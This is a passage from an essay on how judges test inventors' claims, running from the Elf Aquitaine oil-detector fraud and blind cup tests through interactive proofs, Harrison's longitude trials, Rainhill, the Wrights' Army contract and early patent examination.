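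The straight image was much better evidence of fraud than a blank screen would have been. Bonassoli could have blamed a blank screen on a fault or a weak signal, and a genuine but crude detector might have produced a blur. But no detector pointed at a bent ruler would have shown a sharp picture of a straight one, so the picture must have come from somewhere else. Elf's staff then took Omega apart and found two photocopied sheets of the images they had seen that day. Delta used a video recorder with a prerecorded tape, which the operator could play whenever he liked.

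Time's *France* (1984) dates the exposure to 1978, but the auditors' report gives a more reliable date, 24 May 1979. Horowitz therefore bent his ruler eleven months after Elf signed the second contract.

Most of the work stopped soon afterwards. Elf had already seized some of the equipment. At two meetings, on 2 May and 28 June 1979, Chalandon made the decisions that ended the contract. So in the five weeks after the test, Elf was examining the machines and negotiating its way out of the contract.

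Yet in July 1980 Elf began another well based on the device's readings, at Cabo de Gata in south-eastern Spain. During flights in the inventors' aeroplane, the device had indicated oil under a mountain peak in a well-known volcanic region. Elf's managers had to be persuaded to move the well downhill to a place where a rig could stand. The well went through 1,128 metres of volcanic rock and found nothing.

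The auditors give no reason for this well in their conclusions, though they list Spain among the countries where Elf had acquired drilling rights too hastily because of the device. Elf was probably meeting a legal commitment. An obscure company had obtained the Spanish permits in March 1979 on condition that it drill a well within two years, and Elf took over as operator in May 1980. AAPG says the company received its money through a Liechtenstein intermediary backed by Elf. The commitment would explain why Elf drilled in the area, but not why it relied on the device to choose a site at a volcano.

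Some of Elf's managers had probably not given up hope. Paul Alba, who had run much of the project, still told the auditors that nobody could rule out that there had been "something" in it. He argued that Elf had opened only the latest machines and had never examined the earlier ones, which had produced some good results in 1976 and 1977. He was right that Horowitz had tested only one machine. But the inventors had obtained at least some of those early results over known fields, where they could have copied Elf's own data, so those results were not evidence that the earlier machines worked.

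Time magazine puts the total cost at more than $150 million, while AAPG gives estimates ranging from $50 million to $250 million. The inventors promised to repay 43 million Swiss francs if their fortunes improved, and nobody went to prison. The auditors judged that Guillaumat had acted in good faith and believed in the device until early 1979.

Elf could have run a fair test in 1976 for the price of a few flights. Its staff could have chosen 20 areas that the company had already drilled, ten with oil and ten without, where no wells were visible and no results had been published. They could then have kept the results from the inventors and everyone on board. A genuine detector would have sorted the areas correctly, whatever particle it used.

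### A detector that worked when the user knew the answer

Governments have made the same mistake with bomb detectors. Sniffex was a handheld explosives detector that one American newspaper compared to a divining rod. The president of the company that sold it tested it at a public meeting, and it failed to find explosives when the person holding it did not know where they were.

A user's knowledge matters because a small, unnoticed tilt of the wrist can swing a loosely mounted rod. A guard who has seen someone hide the explosive may tilt the rod toward it and honestly believe that the rod found it. Searching the device for hidden electronics would not reveal this, because the information comes from the guard.

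The US Navy's counterterrorism technology task force tested Sniffex, a device sold as an explosives detector, with two trucks carrying half a ton of explosives. The trucks passed within 20 feet of the device, and it did not react. The task force concluded that Sniffex "does not work". The US military nevertheless bought eight of the devices for $50,000.

A test using two trucks loaded with explosives can show that a detector misses explosives, but a detector that reacted to every truck would pass. A fuller test would mix loaded and empty trucks in random order, with an operator who did not know which were loaded. If half of 20 trucks carried explosives, a detector that always reacted would be right about only ten.

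### Two cups

The mathematics of hidden-answer tests is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose a claimant says that two sealed cups contain different wines, and that he can tell them apart by a method he will not explain. The cups look identical to the judge. She lets him examine them, one on the left and one on the right, then sends him out of the room. She tosses a coin and swaps the cups if it lands heads. When he returns, she asks whether she swapped them.

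If he can tell the wines apart, he will always be right. If he cannot, or if the wines are the same, he can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right in each round. A bluffer gets through *n* rounds with probability (½)ⁿ, which is 1/1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty.

The table assumes that 1 claimant in 20 is genuine, as in the earlier example of a weak test, and that genuine claimants never make a mistake.

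| Rounds passed | Chance that a bluffer gets this far | Chance that the claimant is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 10% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 63% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 98% |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 99.998% |

Repetition works here because a bluffer runs a new risk of being caught in every round, though it did not help against the man with a hidden compartment.

These numbers hold only if the judge chooses at random and keeps her choices secret. If she swaps only 30% of the time, a bluffer who always answers "not swapped" gets through ten rounds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, which is about 29 times his chance if she swaps half the time. People are bad at inventing random sequences, so she should use the coin. It is also safer for one person to handle the cups and another, who has not watched, to ask the question, because a judge who knows the answer could reveal it by her expression.

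The rounds must also be independent. If the claimant can leave a fingerprint on one cup in the first round, he can recognise it from then on and needs only one lucky guess. His chance of passing is then one half, even after a thousand rounds. There must be no side channel, such as a difference in the cups' weight, a scratch on one of them or an accomplice in the room.

The judge should also fix the number of rounds in advance and count every attempt. If 1,000 bluffers each try ten rounds, about one will probably pass. A single bluffer who takes the test 1,000 times will also probably pass about once, and he could report only that attempt.

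Real skills are rarely perfect. A taster who is right nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of getting ten rounds in a row right, so a judge who demands perfection will usually reject him. If she instead runs 40 rounds and requires at least 30 right answers, he passes 99.9% of the time and a bluffer passes about 0.1% of the time. This test takes 30 more rounds, but it removes nearly all the false rejections without accepting more bluffers.

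One round of testing may be enough when a question has many possible answers. A claimant who says he can read through walls has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit number. Horowitz's bent ruler was a test of this kind, because Bonassoli had no reason to prepare a picture of one.

### Proofs by questioning

In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff turned this kind of questioning into a theory of proof in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, which introduced interactive proofs. The reader of an ordinary mathematical proof checks a complete written argument, whereas in an interactive proof a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying.

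A proof system of this kind must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful or cunning, can convince her of a false one except with low probability. The usual definition allows false rejections and false acceptances up to a third of the time each, because the verifier can make both as rare as she likes by repeating the questioning and taking the majority verdict.

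The best-known example is the cup test applied to graphs. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic, or the same apart from their labels, if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are the same by writing down the relabelling. To show that they are different, he would have to rule out every possible relabelling, and there are more than two quintillion for two graphs with 20 points each. In the 1980s nobody knew a general way to write a short proof that two graphs are different.

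Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a short interactive one. Both sides have the two graphs, G₀ and G₁, and each round has three steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. She relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.

If the graphs differ, H matches only one of them. The prover can try every relabelling until he finds the match, so he is always right. If the graphs are the same, every relabelled version of G₀ is also a relabelled version of G₁, and the verifier is equally likely to send it whichever she chose. The prover then can't learn anything about the coin from H, and even with unlimited computing power he has only a one in two chance of guessing correctly. The verifier does nothing harder than shuffle labels, yet after twenty correct answers she knows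 that either the graphs are different or the prover has guessed correctly twenty times in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million.

László Babai published a similar system in the same year, in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*. He named the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin, and he let Merlin see Arthur's coin tosses. The cup test would not work if the prover could see the tosses. But in 1986 Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that a verifier who tosses her coins in public can check everything that a verifier who tosses them in secret can, if she asks different questions.

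For graphs, Arthur can ask Merlin to show that a certain list is long. Suppose the two graphs have *n* points each and no symmetries, so each has *n*! different relabelled versions (*n*! is the number of ways to order *n* things). The list of all these versions contains 2 × *n*! graphs if the two graphs differ, because they have no versions in common, but only *n*! if they are the same. Arthur announces a random rule that sorts all possible graphs into bins, picks one bin, and asks Merlin for a graph from the list that falls into it. With a suitable number of bins, Merlin succeeds noticeably more often when the list is twice as long, and he cannot lengthen the list even though he can see the rule and the bin.

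### Claims that do not fit

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, showed that interactive proofs with one prover exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. The memory can grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. These problems include some very hard questions, such as whether the first player can force a win in a complicated game with a fixed number of moves, where the verifier could never play through all the possible games herself. The result later influenced the design of debate between AI systems.

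Most claims about inventions lack the exact statement that all such problems have. Coin tosses cannot settle whether a crane is practical or a treatment is worth its side effects until someone has defined success. The judge also needs questions that she can ask repeatedly. Callias's crane had to stop one particular siege tower, and Rhodes could not repeat the siege twenty times to test the crane by drawing lots.

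The test does not suit claims of inability either. A man who says he cannot tell two wines apart can fail the cup test on purpose, so his failure is not evidence that the wines are the same. If he passes, the judge learns that he can tell the cups apart but not how he does it. If he says he can taste a wine's vintage, she has to give him wines that differ only in vintage.

An oil company can test a detector on areas it has drilled, but it would be buying the detector for areas it hasn't, where nobody yet knows whether there is oil. The best it can do is mix both kinds of area in one flight plan and keep the crew from finding out which are which, so that they cannot try harder, or cheat, only on the areas the company can check. Even then, a detector that passed in the sandstone of one region might still fail in the volcanic rock of another.

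## Trials against a target set in advance: longitude, locomotives and aeroplanes

A hidden-answer test works only if the judge already knows the answer. A judge who wants a job done does not need to know an answer beforehand if he announces a measurable result, the conditions of the trial and the payment before he has seen any device. He then has to measure the result, but he does not need to know how the device works. Fixing the terms early also prevents the claimant from picking a measurement that favours his machine, and the judge from asking for more once it has passed. Duke Friedrich had set Honauer a monthly target for gold, but he paid for the laboratory first. The British Parliament, a railway company and the US Army all promised to pay after the trial.

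### What the Longitude Act asked for

In 1714 sailors could find their latitude (how far north or south they were) but not their longitude (how far east or west). Parliament offered three levels of reward for a method of finding longitude. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* transcribes the clause. The last two columns below convert the clause's accuracy limits for someone who planned to use a clock.

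| Reward | Largest error allowed | Same error in time | Drift per day over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree (60 geographical miles) | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds |
| £15,000 | ⅔ degree (40 miles) | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| £20,000 | ½ degree (30 miles) | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds |

The earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. A navigator can find local time from the sun. If it is noon where he is, and a clock still set to Portsmouth time reads three in the afternoon, he is 45 degrees west of Portsmouth. A clock that is two minutes wrong puts him half a degree out. The voyage to the West Indies took about six weeks, so a clock that gained or lost just under three seconds a day would be two minutes wrong by the end.

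The clock can run fast or slow, as long as its rate, the amount it gains or loses in a day, stays steady and the navigator knows it before he sails. If the clock gains ten seconds every day, he can subtract ten seconds for each day at sea.

Parliament offered the same money for a clock or for an astronomical method, such as using the moon's position among the stars or the eclipses of Jupiter's moons to tell the time at home. Any method had to give a ship's longitude to within the limit on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779* explains that the Act named 24 influential people as Commissioners to judge the claims, and that they later became known as the Board of Longitude.

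### Harrison's watch in Jamaica

John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, spent more than thirty years on the problem. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, his first sea clock went to Lisbon in 1736 and ran much better on the way home than on the way out. History Today's *Longitude* adds that the clock had a very large error when it reached Lisbon, which historians learned only from newly found documents. In 1737 the Commissioners agreed to pay him £500, half of it in advance, to build a better clock. His fourth timekeeper, now called H4, looked like a large pocket watch.

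Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in the winter of 1761–62. *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica*, on mesures.hpdst.gr, records some 81 days between the setting of the watch at Portsmouth and the final check. By then the watch was more than three minutes slow. Historians usually give the error as 5.1 seconds, but Ocean Navigator shows that this figure is shaky. It is what remained after Harrison's side subtracted the loss they expected from the watch's rate before the voyage. The watch had lost 24 seconds in nine days, or about 2.67 seconds a day, which comes to 216 seconds over 81 days.

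The subtraction was legitimate in principle, but the Harrisons had not declared a rate before the voyage, and someone who can choose the rate after seeing the result can make any error disappear. Nine days was also a short time to measure the rate, since a mistake of one second over the nine days at Portsmouth grows to nine seconds over 81 days. No one knew Jamaica's longitude exactly, either. Harrison's supporter James Short used a value that was wrong by nine seconds of time, and correcting it would turn the watch's error of 5.1 seconds into 14.1. Jonathan Betts, a curator at the National Maritime Museum, calls the trial "next to useless". The watch may well have been good enough for the top reward, but the trial could not show it.

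The Commissioners decided that the experiments had "not been sufficient", according to minutes transcribed by Cambridge Digital Library. They ordered a second voyage, but gave Harrison £2,500 because they still thought the watch useful. Harrison complained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767) that they would not let him name anyone to check their calculations, and that he did not see the calculations for three years. The decision was probably correct, but if his account is accurate, the Commissioners gave him good reason to distrust it.

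### The second voyage

For the next trial the Board sent two astronomers, Nevil Maskelyne and Charles Green, ahead to Barbados to measure its longitude again. William Harrison arrived with H4 in May 1764. By then his father had worked out a scale of temperature corrections, which left less freedom to fit the watch's rate to the result. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives the error as 38.4 seconds in seven weeks, less than a third of the error the Act allowed for the £20,000 reward.

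The astronomers' measurement also had an error. mesures.hpdst.gr's *Second Trial of John Harrison’s H.4 to the West Indies*, an extract from a 1966 biography, reports that they compared nine observations of one of Jupiter's moons from Barbados with five from Portsmouth. Their result was 8.77 miles from the modern value, or about 35 seconds of time, so they could not measure the watch's accuracy to within half a minute. Even if this error added to the watch's, the total would be about 74 seconds. That is well inside the two-minute limit, and a judge can rely on a rough measurement when a device beats the target by a wide margin.

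On the same expedition's outward voyage, Maskelyne tested a rival invention, Christopher Irwin's "marine chair", which was supposed to hold an observer steady enough to watch Jupiter's moons from a ship. The Board had given Irwin £500 for it. Maskelyne told his brother that it was "a mere bauble" (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2013). He concluded that the method would never work at sea, because the telescope needed too much magnification for a moving deck.

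### The demand for copies

In February 1765 the Board accepted that H4 had met the strictest limit in the Act. It then advised Parliament to give Harrison only half the reward, less the £2,500 he had already received, once he had explained the watch and handed over his timekeepers. He would get the other £10,000 when further timekeepers had passed a trial. Parliament made this law in May. Harrison thought he had already earned the full amount and had as good a right to it as any landowner had to his estate.

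The old Act required a solution to be "practicable and useful at sea", as Cambridge Digital Library's *Acts of Parliament and awards* notes, so the Board could argue that a watch only one man could make would be useful to very few ships. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers*, Viscount Barrington, the Treasurer of the Navy, told the House of Commons that the Board did not doubt the trial's success but needed to understand the watch and know that others could reproduce it.

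Wanting more than one good voyage was a sensible guard against luck. Suppose a poor watch's errors at the end of a voyage follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of four minutes. It will finish within two minutes on 38% of its voyages. A good watch, with a standard deviation of one minute, will do so on 95%. If the judge asks for two successful voyages, the poor watch's chance falls to 15% and the good one's only to 91%. But more voyages with H4 could not show whether another watchmaker could build a copy.

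The Board wanted Harrison to make the further watches himself, but he pointed out that this could only prove "that I, who have made one Machine, can make another like it". The Board ran a better test when it hired Larcum Kendall, a watchmaker who had heard Harrison's explanation, to copy H4. Harrison complained that Kendall was paid in advance and did not have to guarantee that his watch would run at all.

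Kendall delivered K1, his copy of H4, in January 1770. A committee of watchmakers, astronomers and an instrument maker found that it "agrees in all essential circumstances" with H4, according to the minutes quoted in *Prior to Cook’s second voyage*. Dunn notes in *John Harrison and the Board of Longitude go digital* that Captain James Cook then took K1 on his voyage of 1772–75, along with three timekeepers by John Arnold. Arnold's did badly, but Cook reported that Kendall's had exceeded the hopes of its keenest supporters.

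So a second maker could reproduce the watch, at least with the original in front of him, but not cheaply. The Board had been right to worry about whether ordinary ships could have such timekeepers. Harrison had predicted a price of about £100 within a few years, but K1 cost £450. Marine chronometers, as they came to be called, spread widely only after later makers had simplified the design, around the start of the nineteenth century.

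The treatment of Harrison is harder to defend, because the new Act required him to make more watches after he had already passed the trial. By Harrison's account, his son had asked for a written promise of payment before sailing to Barbados, and Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, told him that this would be "mere Tautology". The Act did not say how many more watches Harrison must make or how the Board would test them. The Board took seven months to settle the number and another eleven to propose a trial. It also refused to lend him H4 as a model, saying that Kendall needed it. If Parliament had asked for copies in 1714, Harrison could have started training other makers years earlier and would have had much less reason to complain.

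He finally appealed to George III, and Parliament voted him £8,750 in 1773. A new Act followed in 1774. According to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks, it halved the rewards and set out the trials for timekeepers in great detail.

### Maskelyne's two roles

Popular histories often blame Maskelyne for Harrison's troubles. Oikofuge's *two books about longitude* summarises the usual story, in which Maskelyne misrepresented H4's performance to protect his preferred method, finding longitude from the moon.

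Maskelyne championed that method and tested it on the way to Barbados. When William Harrison arrived there, he confronted Maskelyne about competing for the reward. But Cambridge Digital Library's *Astronomical observations made at the Island of Barbados* notes that the Harrisons had known about Maskelyne's role and his interest in the moon long before the voyage. Maskelyne and Green then observed on alternate days in front of the captain and three other witnesses. Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765 and joined the Board, but according to a note in Barrington's papers, Commissioners could not win the prize.

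In May 1766 the Board sent H4 to Greenwich, where Maskelyne tested it for ten months. Cambridge Digital Library's *Trials of Harrison's chronometers* describes a box with two locks. The observatory kept one key, and officers from the Royal Hospital at Greenwich held the other. An officer and an observer signed a certificate every day. Maskelyne concluded that the watch could not keep the longitude within half a degree for more than a fortnight.

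Harrison replied that the locks protected only the watch. Maskelyne had taken the key to the observatory clock with which he compared it, and changing the clock would have looked like an error in the watch. Harrison offered no evidence that Maskelyne had done this. He also complained that Maskelyne had ignored the watch's rate, which Harrison had altered in an experiment before handing it over. Lying flat for six weeks, the watch gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, an error of almost three degrees of longitude if uncorrected. Harrison argued that if a navigator had known it gained 16.9 seconds a day, the watch would have met the Act's limits in any six weeks, except during hard frost or when Maskelyne had placed it in positions it would never take at sea. This was a fair point about how to use a watch, but Harrison had again worked out the rate from the trial itself.

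Maskelyne also called H4 "a useful and valuable Invention", especially when combined with observations of the moon. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, describes Cook's navigators using the two together, periodically checking the watch against the moon. There is no good evidence that Maskelyne falsified anything, although historians should be careful with the Board's minutes, which from 1765 often relied on his notes. The Board still made a mistake in leaving the reference clock to a man who favoured a rival method, when another astronomer could have looked after it.

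### Five engines at Rainhill

The directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway needed only days to test whether a locomotive could do what they wanted. In 1829 they had not decided whether to pull their trains with locomotives or, as their consultants preferred, with ropes and stationary engines. They offered £500 for the best locomotive that met a published list of conditions. A six-ton engine had to pull 20 tons at ten miles an hour with a steam pressure of no more than 50 pounds per square inch, and a lighter engine could pull proportionately less. No engine could cost more than £550.

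The judges settled the detailed procedure only in October, when the engines were already gathering at Rainhill, near Liverpool. Each engine would pull three times its own weight back and forth along a short level track until it had covered 35 miles, roughly the distance from Liverpool to Manchester. It would then take on fuel and water and repeat the run.

| Entrant | Builder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
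| *Rocket* | George and Robert Stephenson, with Henry Booth | Finished, averaging about 12 mph with its load |
| *Novelty* | John Braithwaite and John Ericsson | Nearly 30 mph without a load, then repeated breakdowns |
| *Sans Pareil* | Timothy Hackworth | Over the weight limit, ran well, broke down before the end |
| *Perseverance* | Timothy Burstall | Too slow, withdrew |
| *Cycloped* | Thomas Brandreth | Driven by a horse on a treadmill, dropped out |

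The crowd favoured *Novelty*, and a company that bought engines after a short demonstration might well have chosen it. *Novelty* failed because the judges required a whole day's work. *Rocket* won the prize, and the railway adopted locomotives.

The judges let *Sans Pareil* run although it was too heavy for its four wheels. It broke down, but the company later bought it. It worked on another railway for years, so a buyer who relied only on the trial would have rejected a usable engine.

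The Rainhill trials also had a conflict of interest. George Stephenson was the railway's engineer, and Nicholas Wood, one of the three judges, was his old colleague. This conflict caused less trouble than Maskelyne's because thousands of spectators could see which engines had stopped.

### The Wrights and the US Army

In January 1905 Wilbur and Orville Wright told their congressman that they had made 105 flights the previous year, including two of five minutes each. They offered to supply the government with flying machines "of agreed specification, at a contract price". In a reply printed in Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification refused to pay for experiments, though the Wrights had not asked it to, and said it wanted to see a machine that already worked.

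The Ordnance Board had reasons to be wary. It received many such proposals and had helped to finance the scientist Samuel Langley's aeroplane, which crashed into the Potomac twice in 1903.

In October the Wrights, who had just flown 24 miles, offered the Army safer terms. It would accept a machine only after a flight of at least 25 miles at 30 miles an hour or more, and the price would depend on the machine's performance. The Ordnance Board asked for drawings so that it could decide whether the machine was practicable. When the Wrights asked what performance it would require, the Board answered that it "does not care to formulate any requirements" until someone had produced a machine that could fly level with an operator on board. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wrote "They are the judges" and told his friend that he and his brother could not reasonably object.

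The Ordnance Board could easily have avoided this false rejection by measuring the machine's performance instead of insisting on understanding how it worked. The Wrights made this harder by refusing to fly for a buyer who had not signed a contract. When a British military attaché asked to see a flight, they offered him witnesses instead. He answered that the War Office had already read plenty of descriptions by people who had supposedly seen aeroplanes fly.

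Both sides had reasonable concerns, since a spectator might copy the machine and a buyer could not rely on stories about it. A conditional contract solves both problems because the buyer commits before seeing the machine but pays only if it performs. The Wrights had proposed that Britain pay £500 for every mile of their longest trial flight, and nothing if they failed to reach ten miles. Britain rejected the offer in December 1906.

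President Theodore Roosevelt took an interest in aeroplanes in 1907, and that December the US Army's Signal Corps invited bids for one. The terms, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486*, required a machine that could carry two people and stay in the air for an hour. The Army would pay the full price for a speed of 40 miles an hour. It would add 10% for each extra mile an hour, up to 44, deduct 10% for each mile an hour below 40, and reject anything slower than 36. It would pay nothing before a successful trial, and every bidder had to send a cheque for a tenth of the price as security. Only three of the 41 bids met the formal requirements, and two of those three bidders never delivered a machine that flew.

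The Army based these terms partly on what the Wrights had said they could do, but the trial was still a real test. According to the web page *Signal Corps Specification No. 486*, the brothers had never carried a passenger, flown faster than 35 miles an hour or taught anyone else to fly.

Orville Wright began flying at Fort Myer, Virginia, in September 1908 and several times stayed up for more than an hour. On 17 September a propeller broke and the machine crashed. Orville was badly hurt, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died. The Army extended the deadline. In July 1909 Orville flew for an hour and 12 minutes with a passenger. Three days later he flew a ten-mile course, averaging 37.7 miles an hour against the wind and 47.4 with it. The mean of the two, which roughly cancels the effect of the wind, is 42.6. The contract counted only whole miles an hour, so he earned a 20% bonus.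 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army’s Specification No. 486* gives the price as $25,000 plus $5,000 for the extra speed. The Army could have made a similar deal almost four years earlier.

### How a good target can mislead

Extra attempts protect an honest inventor from bad luck, but they also make it easier for a poor machine to pass. The Army allowed three tries at the one-hour flight. An aeroplane with a 30% chance of completing the flight on each try would succeed at least once about 66% of the time. A judge could instead require two successes in three tries, which this aeroplane would achieve only 22% of the time, while a good machine could still pass after a single breakdown.

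A device can also meet the target reliably and still disappoint its buyer. A clock that drifted by 2.9 seconds a day would have barely qualified for the £20,000 prize on a voyage to the West Indies. Over Cook's three years at sea, the same drift would have put his longitude off by 13 degrees, unless he corrected the clock by astronomical observation. Schaffer adds that sailors had little use for an exact position without accurate charts, which the Act did nothing to provide. The Army's trial measured speed and endurance but could not show how often pilots would crash over years of flying. By 1914 so many had died that the Army condemned aeroplanes with the propeller behind the pilot, including its Wright machines.

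Some goals take too long to measure. Judges could measure H4's error within weeks, but they could not tell whether a harbour wall would last a century before the builder wanted his money. They could soak samples of the mortar in brine, but they would still need an expert to tell them whether mortar decays the same way in a bucket as in the sea. They could also hold back part of the payment for twenty years, but few builders could afford to wait.

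Harrison could hardly have afforded even the ordinary wait. He started adapting his clocks for use at sea in 1726 and did not pass a trial to the Board's satisfaction until 1764. The Commissioners partly supported him with advances, which Oikofuge puts at £3,250 over 24 years, for timekeepers that had not yet met any of the Act's targets.

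## Disclosure and rebuilding: how patent systems checked inventions

The Board of Longitude asked for copies of Harrison's watch only after the original had passed its trial at sea. Under modern patent law, every inventor must meet a similar requirement at the start by filing a specification, a written description from which someone with ordinary skill in the trade could make the invention. A judge who cannot follow the description can have a competent stranger build the invention from it and see whether it works.

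Having a stranger build the invention in his own workshop, with his own materials, also rules out most sources of hidden help. If Bessler had been obliged to describe his wheel, a wheelwright in another town could have copied the drum and the weights. The copy would not have turned unless the description also mentioned the helper next door who turned the original.

A builder's failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the builder may have been clumsy or the description incomplete. Suppose that 60% of competent builders can make a working copy from a true description, and that 2% mistakenly report success with a false one. If 1 description in 20 is true, one builder's success raises the chance that this one is true to 61%. If the judge hires three builders and requires two successes, true descriptions pass 65% of the time and false ones about 0.1%, so a pass raises the chance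 to 97%. This calculation holds only if the builders work separately, since three people who borrow the same faulty meter will make the same mistake.

For about three centuries, governments granted privileges to inventors without asking for a description that would have let others test the invention by rebuilding it. They relied on experts, demonstrations and deadlines instead.

### Galileo's pump

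In 1594 the Venetian Senate gave Galileo, then a professor at Padua, a 20-year privilege for a water pump. According to Biagioli (2006), in *Patent republic*, the document describes the pump in two lines, as one that would keep twenty spouts running with one horse. The officials who evaluated the application endorsed it, although they reported that they had seen neither the pump nor a model of it. The privilege would lapse if Galileo did not put the pump to work within a year.

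Hindle (2018) writes in *Inventing Venice* that Galileo reportedly demonstrated a prototype to a panel of experts at a villa in Padua. If he did, the demonstration probably came after the grant, or else the officials who recommended the privilege did not attend.

Historians also disagree about how often Venetian officials tested inventions. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2017), in *The Diffusion of New Institutions*, say that the examination usually included a working test, the *experienza*, before the grant. According to Biagioli, officials rarely tested an invention unless the inventor also wanted public money. Neither source counts the tests, but Galileo's case shows that an applicant could get a patent without being tested.

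Some grants included time for a trial. In 1492 two men who proposed to dig mud out of the canals got six months to try their method before a fifty-year privilege began. In 1569 Ambrosio Bizozero of Milan got two years to try his process for draining swamps and building embankments.

Biagioli argues that the deadlines for putting an invention to work served as delayed technical examinations, which the inventor carried out himself. Belfanti (2006), in *Between mercantilism and market*, similarly concludes that Venice examined applications mainly for their political and economic effects and left the quality of the device to the market. This posed little risk to the state. If Galileo's pump failed, Venice lost at most a year in which nobody else could build one like it, though a landowner who bought a bad pump in that year lost his money.

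Venice also consulted the guilds, whose members knew the trades best but often had reason to keep a new machine out. The silk spinners, for example, opposed a new water-powered mill for spinning and throwing silk. Comino and colleagues cite an estimate of more than a thousand applications for the several hundred privileges granted in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The records describe only the successful applications, so nobody can tell how many of the others failed because the invention was bad.

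### Two windmills near Gouda

Simon Stevin, an engineer and mathematician from Bruges, patented a drainage mill in the Dutch Republic in 1588. Ordinary mills lifted water with a wheel of 20 or 24 narrow boards. Stevin's wheel turned slowly and had six large boards, with strips of wood on greased leather along their edges to stop water from leaking back.

On 26 March 1590 a notary recorded a trial of Simon Stevin's mill design, in a document that *The Principal Works of Simon Stevin* (1966) reprints. A carpenter had rebuilt the mill at Stolwijk, near Gouda, to Stevin's plan, and it pumped into the same basin as an older mill beside it. Stevin chose two witnesses, and the local bailiff and dike officials chose two more. The old mill pumped for three hours by an hourglass, and the witnesses marked the change in the water level. The rebuilt mill then pumped for one hour. Stevin's witnesses declared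 that it had moved as much water in that hour as the old mill had in three. The officials' witnesses agreed, except that they saw a very small difference.

The arrangement was fair in several ways. Each side had its own observers, and they measured water instead of arguing about boards and leather. The old mill went first, which probably favoured it, since it pumped into a lower basin. But the notary recorded nothing about the wind. Wind power grows with the cube of wind speed, so a wind 44% faster would have tripled a mill's output even without Stevin's changes. Alternating the mills every half hour would have reduced the effect of a lucky gust.

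Better evidence came from Kralingen, near Rotterdam, where a mill of the new type had run for four years by 1594. Local officials declared that it drained more water than three old mills had together. Favorable winds could hardly have lasted long enough to explain the difference.

The trial at Stolwijk took place two years after Stevin received his patent, so it cannot have been a condition of the grant. It would have been more useful for persuading the boards that bought mills. According to Belfanti, Dutch authorities at first examined applications strictly, using a description, drawing or model and sometimes outside experts. From 1635 they gradually stopped these examinations and relied on the requirement to put the invention to work within a year. Buning (2013), in *Privileged knowledge*, argues that the procedures nevertheless had a wider influence, because they gave craftsmen and scholars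 a model for carrying out experiments.

### The diver and the silver ore

Jerónimo de Ayanz, a soldier who had been in charge of Spain's mines, asked King Philip III for a privilege covering more than fifty inventions. They included furnaces, mills, diving equipment and a machine that used steam to force water out of mines. According to García Tapia's *Ingeniería e invención en el Siglo de Oro*, Ayanz had to show that the inventions worked, and he asked for the court's most respected scientists and engineers to inspect them.

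In August 1602 a diver wearing Ayanz's equipment stayed underwater in the river at Valladolid for more than an hour while the king watched. The air in an ordinary diving bell became unbreathable after about a quarter of an hour, so the diver must have been getting fresh air. The king granted the privilege in 1606. García Tapia writes that all of Ayanz's machines worked, but an inspection in Valladolid could not show whether the steam machine would empty a deep mine. The Rhodians had made the same mistake about scale with Callias's crane.

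Ayanz also proposed a competition to find a treatment for the difficult dark silver ores of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. Competitors would send their methods in sealed envelopes, scientists chosen by the king would test each one, and the best would go to the mines for a further trial. The officials responsible for American mining refused. One objected that nobody would find a method in Spain when so many experiments in the Indies had failed.

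Ayanz worked out a process that used copper and had a detailed report sent to the miners anonymously. According to García Tapia, they adopted it with great success, and one of them wrote that it had cost the town nothing because nobody knew who had invented it. If Ayanz was the source, this was a better test than the one the king watched by the river, because strangers followed written instructions on their own ore, could weigh the silver, and could not be swayed by the inventor's reputation.

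### A steamboat at Lyon

France kept up technical examination the longest. Merchants and craftsmen judged the applications at first, and the Académie des sciences took over in the second half of the seventeenth century. Belfanti connects this to the Académie being a public body that supplied the monarchy with expertise. After 1660, the English state merely registered patents and did not vouch for them.

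The French system could be demanding, as the Marquis de Jouffroy d'Abbans found. On 15 July 1783 his steamboat travelled up the Saône at Lyon for about a quarter of an hour in front of a large crowd. He applied for a privilege with a certified account of the trip, and the government consulted the Académie. In January 1784 the minister replied that the Lyon trial was not enough, but that Jouffroy could have a fifteen-year privilege if he took a boat several leagues up the Seine carrying 300,000 pounds of cargo.

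The examiners were right to be cautious, since a quarter-hour trial is weak evidence that an engine can haul freight all day. But Jouffroy could not afford another boat, and he never got the privilege. Venice would have lost little by granting him one that expired if he failed to use it. A government that wanted steamboats could also have paid for the second trial.

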